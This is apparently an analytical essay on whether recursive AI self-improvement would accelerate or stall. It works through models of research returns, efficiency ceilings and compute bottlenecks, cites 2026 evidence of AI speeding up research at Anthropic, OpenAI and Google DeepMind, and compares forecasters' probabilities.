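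Bostrom thought recalcitrance might fall. According to a forum *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, he based this on past progress in hardware and software, which he took to show that ability doubled every 18 months. If constant outside effort produced those doublings, recalcitrance must have halved each time. Once a system supplied its own effort, its ability would in theory become infinite after 26 months. Thorstad replies that intelligence never doubled at that rate, because it grew more slowly than hardware, so recalcitrance has been rising. He is right that this evidence doesn't support a fall in recalcitrance, but Bostrom doesn't need one for growth to accelerate. If a system supplies its own effort, its ability grows exponentially when recalcitrance is constant, and growth still speeds up in absolute terms when recalcitrance rises more slowly than ability.

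### Returns above one and below one

Economists' models of innovation make the disagreement easier to measure. Let r be the number of times software efficiency (how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing) doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. For Moore's law, the corresponding figure is the "almost five" above.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling software efficiency doubles the amount of research it can do. The next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last, but the effort now arrives twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

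2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before it. If r is 1, all doublings take equally long and growth is exponential. If r is 1.2, each takes 11% less time than the last. If r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer, and progress slows down even though AI keeps getting better at research.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a study for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated r for the moment when AI first fully automates AI research. Their estimates range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. If every value in that range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, there is a 58% chance that r is above 1. They put the limit on software efficiency between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the starting level, or between a million and ten million billion times as efficient. They guessed there was about a 60% chance of more than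 three years' worth of progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth.

The estimate of the distance to the limit is the weakest of these. Part of it comes from comparing AI training with human learning, since the brain shows that much more efficient learning is possible. Davidson says in the comments that he estimated the gains beyond the brain mainly by asking various people how large they thought those gains could be. He calls the results especially speculative and accepts that a fair range would be much wider, which would make dramatic intelligence explosions more likely.

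### A ceiling at ten, or at a million

To illustrate how r and the ceiling affect a takeoff, suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 6 months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, which corresponds to an r of about 1.5. The table gives the time to reach three possible ceilings. The last column gives the times if each doubling instead takes 20% longer than the one before, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8.

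| Ceiling, relative to today | Each doubling 20% shorter | Each doubling 20% longer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 16 months | 25 months |
| 1,000 times | 27 months | 13 years |
| 1 million times | 30 months | 92 years |

With doublings getting shorter, growth follows the same path over the first 16 months whether the ceiling is at ten or at a million, so nobody could tell from the curve which ceiling lay ahead. The higher ceiling then allows another 100,000-fold improvement in only 14 months. So if r stays above 1 until growth hits the ceiling, the ceiling mainly determines how far growth goes, and r determines how fast it gets there. Proving that a ceiling exists therefore does little to help predict a takeoff unless the proof also shows where the ceiling is. The physical limits on computing, for example, are far above what today's machines can do.

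A low ceiling may not be harmless, because small advantages can add up to near-certain victory in direct competition, as Gwern points out about Go. Efficiency also differs from ability. Ten times the efficiency might mean ten times as many copies of the same system, or one system with ten times as much training.

A real ceiling probably reduces the returns to research gradually, rather than leaving them unchanged until software reaches the limit. As software approaches the limit, each doubling of effort must yield less improvement, so r must fall past 1 towards zero. Suppose r starts at 1.2 and falls by the same amount with each twofold improvement in software, reaching zero at the limit. It then reaches 1, and progress stops accelerating, after a sixth of those doublings. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range, that would happen after a 70-fold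 improvement, when software was still far from the limit.

In this version, the height of the ceiling also affects speed. Suppose efficiency initially doubles every 6 months and r falls steadily from 1.2.

| Improvement | Limit at 10⁶ times today | Limit at 10¹⁶ times today |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 19 months | 17 months |
| 1,000 times | almost 9 years | almost 4 years |

The early paths are still hard to tell apart, but the lower ceiling more than doubles the time to a thousandfold improvement. There is no good evidence about how r falls in practice. Developers might keep finding easy improvements until shortly before the limit, or run out of them much sooner.

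### Running out of experiments

In the model, twice as much research labour produces twice as much research. But AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and a million automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would soon be waiting for one another's experiments to finish. Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Tamay Besiroglu raised this objection in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It is similar to Chollet's argument about surroundings, with computing power as the limiting part of the environment.

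How much this matters depends on how well labour can substitute for experiments. A standard formula from economics is

S = (½·L^ρ + ½·K^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where S is the speed of research, L the amount of labour and K the computing power for experiments, each as a multiple of its starting value. The number ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is close to zero, S is the square root of L times K, so 100 times the labour makes research 10 times as fast, and there is no upper limit. When ρ is −0.4, even unlimited labour makes research only 5.7 times as fast. At ρ = −0.2 the limit is 32 times. Small differences in ρ therefore change the conclusion completely, and nobody has measured it well for AI research.

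A negative ρ caps the speed of research without changing how capable AI can eventually become. At 5.7 times the normal speed, ten years of progress would take about 21 months. That would still be a very fast takeoff, but progress would not keep accelerating. Even with ρ at zero, fixed computing power makes acceleration harder to sustain. Doubling the labour then makes research only 41% faster, so if r counts labour and experiments together, it has to be above 2 rather than 1 for each doubling to take less time than the last.

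Defenders of a software explosion answer that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a new method trains the same model with a tenth of the computing power, the same chips can run ten times as many experiments on models of that quality. This argument is strongest when the results of small experiments carry over to large ones. Some of the biggest past gains depended on scale, as the comparison of LSTMs with transformers showed, so researchers who could run only small experiments might have underrated them.

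The stock of chips won't stay fixed either. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes a software explosion from two broader kinds. In one, AI also designs better chips, and in the other, AI and robots also build the factories and the rest of the supply chain. These would start more gradually, because factories take years to build, but could become very fast. The paper estimates that the feedback loops could raise effective computing power by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. A takeoff could therefore stall at a software ceiling and resume later through hardware. The paper also argues that a software explosion would probably concentrate power in one company or country, while the broadest kind would spread it over many industries and countries.

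### If the ceiling belongs to the transformer

The discussion so far has assumed a single ceiling for all software. If each architecture has its own ceiling, an AI takeoff might happen in steps. Progress would slow as developers approached the ceiling of one architecture, then speed up again when someone found an architecture with a higher ceiling.

Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, raised this possibility in a conversation that Patel hosted in September (*AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). Asked why there might be no explosion by 2036, O'Neill wondered how far transformers trained with reinforcement learning are from the best learner that today's chips could run. According to 张's Chinese article on the conversation, *我们距离RSI还有多远*, O'Neill compared AI to Moore's law, whose smooth curve depended on many separate breakthroughs.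 If further progress needs a fundamentally new method and today's AI can't invent one, AI could hit a ceiling and stay there.

The outcome depends on whether the transformer's ceiling is high enough for it to invent its successor. If it is, automated researchers could look for the next design themselves. Suppose growth stops at ten times today's efficiency, as in the first row of the earlier table, and finding a better design would take today's researchers ten years. If AI makes the search ten times as fast, the stall lasts a year. If the discovery needs an ability that transformers lack, and people have to make it at their own pace, the stall could last the full ten years.

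Capability might jump suddenly when a new design arrived after a stall. Companies could keep building data centres during the stall, and the new design could immediately use all the extra chips that hadn't helped the old one past its ceiling. If computing power doubled every year during a three-year stall, the new design would start with eight times what had been available when progress stopped. People who had taken the plateau as evidence of a lasting ceiling would have little warning. OpenAI's loss curve, which was nearly flat for almost three years and then fell steeply, shows that such a pattern is possible, whatever caused it in that case.

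How long a stall would last depends on what kind of discovery a new architecture is. O'Neill distinguishes research with a clear, measurable goal from research whose goal nobody can specify beforehand. His example of the second kind is the decision to train a network to predict large amounts of text, while DeepMind was trying to reach general intelligence through games. He sees the decision as a leap of human intuition and says nobody knows whether AI can make such leaps.

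Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, is more optimistic about inventions like the transformer. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. By 2017, many researchers had already noticed that attention made training easier to run in parallel and helped information travel across long sequences. The transformer would then be a combination of known ideas, a kind of discovery AI has recently done well at in mathematics. Patel adds that AI companies mostly want methods that measurably work and can do without new theory, so the kind of persistence that helps with proofs should be more useful to them than to mathematicians.

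This is plausible, but it's easier to argue that an invention could have come earlier once we know which ideas to combine. AI systems also did poorly when Epoch AI directly tested whether they could invent a training method. Searching many combinations requires a reliable way to test each one, and an architecture's advantage may show up only in large, expensive training runs.

Developing several designs at once would shorten the stalls or hide them. If one company's approach levels off while another's is still improving, the best system keeps getting better, and a chart of the leading models shows a fairly smooth line. Some ceilings also apply to a single base model rather than a whole architecture. Beren Millidge, another guest in that conversation, says that a base model will level off if its developer keeps training it indefinitely, which is why companies eventually train a new one. Training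 the new model takes months at most, so nobody outside the company is likely to notice this kind of ceiling.

### What the companies measured in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, the most detailed evidence from companies where AI already did part of the research came from Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October, examining internal data on models, computing power and staff and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it.

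The estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. It also concerns well-defined tasks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress would take roughly ten times as much research labour. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power, so if only the methods improve faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Assuming that labour and experiments count equally and ρ is zero, research labour has to grow by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten because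 faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster.

Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close, but self-reports are weak evidence. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. Her calculation also can't show that experiments aren't a bottleneck, because it assumes a value of ρ at which they never become a hard limit. With ρ at −0.4, methods could still improve two to three times as fast, but the maximum speed-up would be 5.7 times.

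The pace of progress could also double with r below 1. When AI begins to do a large share of the research, the amount of research rises, and progress speeds up whatever r is. The faster pace would then gradually fade if r is below 1, unless computing power or labour from other sources kept rising, but would keep increasing if r is above 1. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That is some evidence that r is above 1, but one year of faster progress is a short time in which to see returns diminish.

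OpenAI's figures mostly measure how much its researchers use AI. *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post by OpenAI, announced an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Patel's essay, the top 10% of its researchers by coding-agent use went from using about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. By November, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) was reporting daily bills of up to $23,000.

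Spending on agents measures an input to research, and OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind such figures. People still choose the research priorities. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks on which agents worked for four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. If AI did half of all research work in no time and people did the rest at their old speed, research would only become twice as fast, or ten times as fast if AI did 90% of the work. A ceiling on a single skill, such as choosing which results to pursue, could therefore limit the speed of research even if AI far surpassed people at everything else.

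In October, by contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) described no significant acceleration in Google DeepMind's AI progress, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

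The two statements may not conflict. AI could help a company release models more often without making the frontier advance faster, and claims in an interview tend to be less precise than claims in a safety report. Google may also be at an earlier stage than Anthropic. But if AI had already made research much faster everywhere, a steady index at one of the largest developers would be hard to explain.

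### One chance in five, or better than even

In November, Patel brought together Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Patel asked how likely an intelligence explosion was to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Patel gave Erdil's figure as about 20%, and Erdil said 10% to 20% over the next three years.

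Neither Erdil nor Kokotajlo based his forecast on a ceiling close to human level. Erdil doubts that better AI could use a fixed pool of computing power so much more efficiently that the feedback continues over many orders of magnitude. In the model's terms, he doubts that r stays high enough for long enough once experiments become scarce. He still expects full automation, with a median date of 2040. Kokotajlo accepts that today's systems have weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, but he expects AI to remove these weaknesses and the ceilings they impose fairly quickly once it does the research.

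Patel has moved closer to Kokotajlo's view. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still argues that the models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at ordinary jobs. His forecast therefore depends on AI research being easier to automate than most office work, or at least relying less on the abilities the models lack.

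Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that the gap between their probabilities wasn't huge, and that even Erdil's was high enough to require a serious plan. Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, so part of their disagreement may soon be settled.
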